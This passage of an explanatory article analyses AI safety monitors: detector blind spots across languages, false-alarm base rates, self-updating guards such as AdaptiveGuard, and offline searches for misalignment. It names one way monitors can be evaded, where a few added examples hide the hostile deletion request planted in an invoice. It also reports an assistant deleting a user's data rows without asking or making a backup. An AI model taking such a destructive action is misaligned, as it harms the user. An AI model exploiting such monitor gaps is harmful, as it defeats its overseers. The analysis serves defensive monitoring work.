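| With Mahalanobis | 98.4% |
| With both | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 7.6% |

The guard's perfect result doesn't show that it works in Swahili, because MOOD has no harmful conversations in Swahili and a guard that never flagged anything in the language would do equally well. *CREST* (2025), which introduces a guard model for 100 languages, warns that guards can block a harmful query in a widely used language and miss the same query in one with less training data.

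Ganguly and colleagues' tests have the opposite gap. They report that their detector, built only on safe English text, reaches an AUROC of about 0.98 on toxic prompts in each of 14 languages. But the safe prompts came from their own held-out English corpus, so the tests don't show whether the detector would accept harmless prompts in Japanese or Arabic. It separated toxic English prompts from safe ones just as well, so it must respond to more than the language.

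Feng and colleagues reduced the false alarms by adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Mahalanobis detector. Average recall on the unsafe sets stayed at 44.8%, but those sets aren't in Swahili, so the result doesn't show whether the repaired monitor would catch harmful Swahili conversations.

### Could the same repair teach a monitor to accept mismatches?

It is surprising that 20 examples could make such a difference among tens of thousands. The reason is that Mahalanobis distance divides by the spread of the reference data in each direction, and a few very distant points increase the spread a lot. Suppose a detector has $n$ reference conversations with a standard deviation of 1 along some direction, and the operator adds $k$ examples at a distance $d$ along it. If $k$ is small compared with $n$, a new conversation at the same place gets a distance of approximately

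$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{1 + k d^2/n}}$$

With 40,000 reference conversations and 20 examples, the examples' distance falls from 100 to 41, but a distance of 3 falls only to 2.99.

So a few examples can hide a mismatch that used to score very high, but they hardly change the score of a subtle one. Suppose the hospital's detector gives a very high score to any deletion request in a billing session. Reviewers clear 20 alarms from patients who want expired card details removed, and the operator adds those sessions to the reference data. If the representations of deletion requests in billing all lie in the same direction, the scores for all of them could then fall sharply, including the score for the one that a stranger hid in an invoice. A nearest-neighbour detector could stop flagging even subtle mismatches. If it uses the distance to the fifth-closest reference request as its score, 20 similar examples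 are enough to give any request near them a low score.

The repair is reasonable for Swahili, because a conversation's language doesn't indicate whether it is dangerous. But when a request clashes with its context, the detector should flag that unusual combination. After the repair, only the guard model could separate harmful deletions from harmless ones, so the hospital should give it labelled examples of both. Reviewers would also need to read the whole session, because someone who saw only "Delete the old records and confirm when done" would have no reason to reject it.

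### One million requests

Even a 1% false positive rate produces many false alarms when real mismatches are rare. Suppose the hospital's model receives a million requests, of which 100 are true mismatches, and its monitor has a recall of 45%. The monitor catches 45 mismatches and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900 requests, or 9,999. Only about one alarm in 223 is real. At two minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take about 335 hours.

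In general, if a share $\pi$ of requests are mismatches, the precision (the share of alarms that are real) is

$$\frac{\text{recall} \times \pi}{\text{recall} \times \pi + \text{false positive rate} \times (1-\pi)}$$

Neglecting $\pi$ is called the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict harmful actions, reports precision for a population in which 8% of cases are harmful. The hospital's monitor would have a precision of 80% at that rate, but its precision is 0.45% at one mismatch in 10,000 requests. For half of its alarms to be real with the same recall, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one ordinary request in 22,000.

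For this reason, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* reports recall at a fixed false positive rate instead of F1. The hospital's monitor would have an F1 of 0.62 on a test with equal numbers of mismatches and ordinary requests, but only 0.009 on its real traffic.

The example's assumptions favor the monitor. The 45% recall comes from MOOD's average, which includes familiar harms. With the 2.7% recall that the guard and Mahalanobis distance had on missing tools, the hospital would find about three mismatches among the same 10,000 alarms. The example also assumes that all traffic resembles the reference data. If 2% of requests were in an unfamiliar language and the monitor flagged 98.4% of them, false alarms would rise to about 29,500.

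Raising the threshold may not help much. Yan, Gao and colleagues (*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, 2026) examined 510 alarms from monitors of AI agents and found that between 39% and 58% were false, depending on the monitor and dataset. Real and false alarms had similar scores, so no cutoff separated them cleanly. The share of false alarms would be higher on live traffic, where unsafe sessions are presumably much rarer. Yan and colleagues also cite evidence that repeated false warnings make people trust a system less and respond to it less readily.

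One proposed method ranks the alarms so that reviewers can clear the likely false ones first. It learns from conversations that people have verified as safe. The difficulty is that those conversations passed the monitor, while false alarms are safe conversations that it flagged, so the two groups differ systematically. The ranking's average precision was 0.64, compared with roughly 0.4 to 0.6 for a random order. This would save reviewers some work, but they would still have to look for the real alarms.

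### AdaptiveGuard and learning from flagged inputs

A monitor can train on unusual prompts automatically instead of sending them to a person. Yang and colleagues built AdaptiveGuard to do this, working with Transurban, a toll-road company with a customer-service assistant. AdaptiveGuard is a guard model based on GPT-2, with 137 million parameters. It flags a prompt as OOD if its Mahalanobis distances from the centre of the safe training prompts and the centre of the unsafe ones are both too large.

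Unlike MOOD's detectors, AdaptiveGuard trains with OOD examples. It uses 17,176 known jailbreaks to learn to separate the energy scores of ordinary and unusual prompts. In a test on ten kinds of jailbreak, including Base64 and translation into Zulu, it flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks with a precision of 96.8%. These figures imply that it also flagged about 3.5% of ordinary prompts, although the threshold would have flagged only 1% of the training data.

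Each flagged prompt triggers a small update to the guard. For a typical kind of attack, AdaptiveGuard reached its best recall on held-out examples after two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard. The kind that took longest needed 38. AdaptiveGuard's F1 on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85%. However, two thirds of those prompts were unsafe, so a guard that flagged everything would score 80% if F1 treats unsafe prompts as the positive class.

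The bigger problem is that all 992 prompts used in the update experiment were jailbreaks that the detector had correctly flagged. On live traffic, most flagged prompts would be harmless. With the hospital's numbers, even a detector that caught every mismatch and had a 1% false positive rate would trigger 100 updates from real mismatches and 9,999 from ordinary requests. If every update trained the guard to treat the flagged prompt as unsafe, the guard would soon learn to block harmless requests. The experiment couldn't detect this because its ordinary test prompts were short and in natural language. For example, a guard that learned to block all Zulu would have done well on the Zulu jailbreaks, and the experiment didn't test harmless Zulu prompts.

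AdaptiveGuard's automatic updates could therefore teach the guard to reject whatever is unusual, which is the opposite of the Swahili repair's mistake. In both cases, a person needs to label the flagged inputs. The hospital's deletion request might never reach that person, because AdaptiveGuard scores each prompt without its conversation and the request is common in the pooled traffic.

### Looking for unforeseen failures in live traffic

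Some developers search real conversations for failures they didn't anticipate. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) at OpenAI had reasoning models search past ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's mood got worse, then judge whether the assistant had done something wrong. Conversations where the mood got worse were about twice as likely to violate OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. A signal that only doubles the likelihood would make a poor alarm for a rare failure, but it is useful for deciding which conversations to examine first.

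This search runs offline, so it can't stop a request, but it can use evidence that an input monitor never has. In one conversation, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data, and it was unclear whether the user wanted whole rows deleted. The assistant wrote code that deleted the rows, without asking or making a backup. The judge model identified the mistake from the user's next message, which reported that all the data was gone.

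OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar experience with a model built for long tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, and added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions before restoring limited access.
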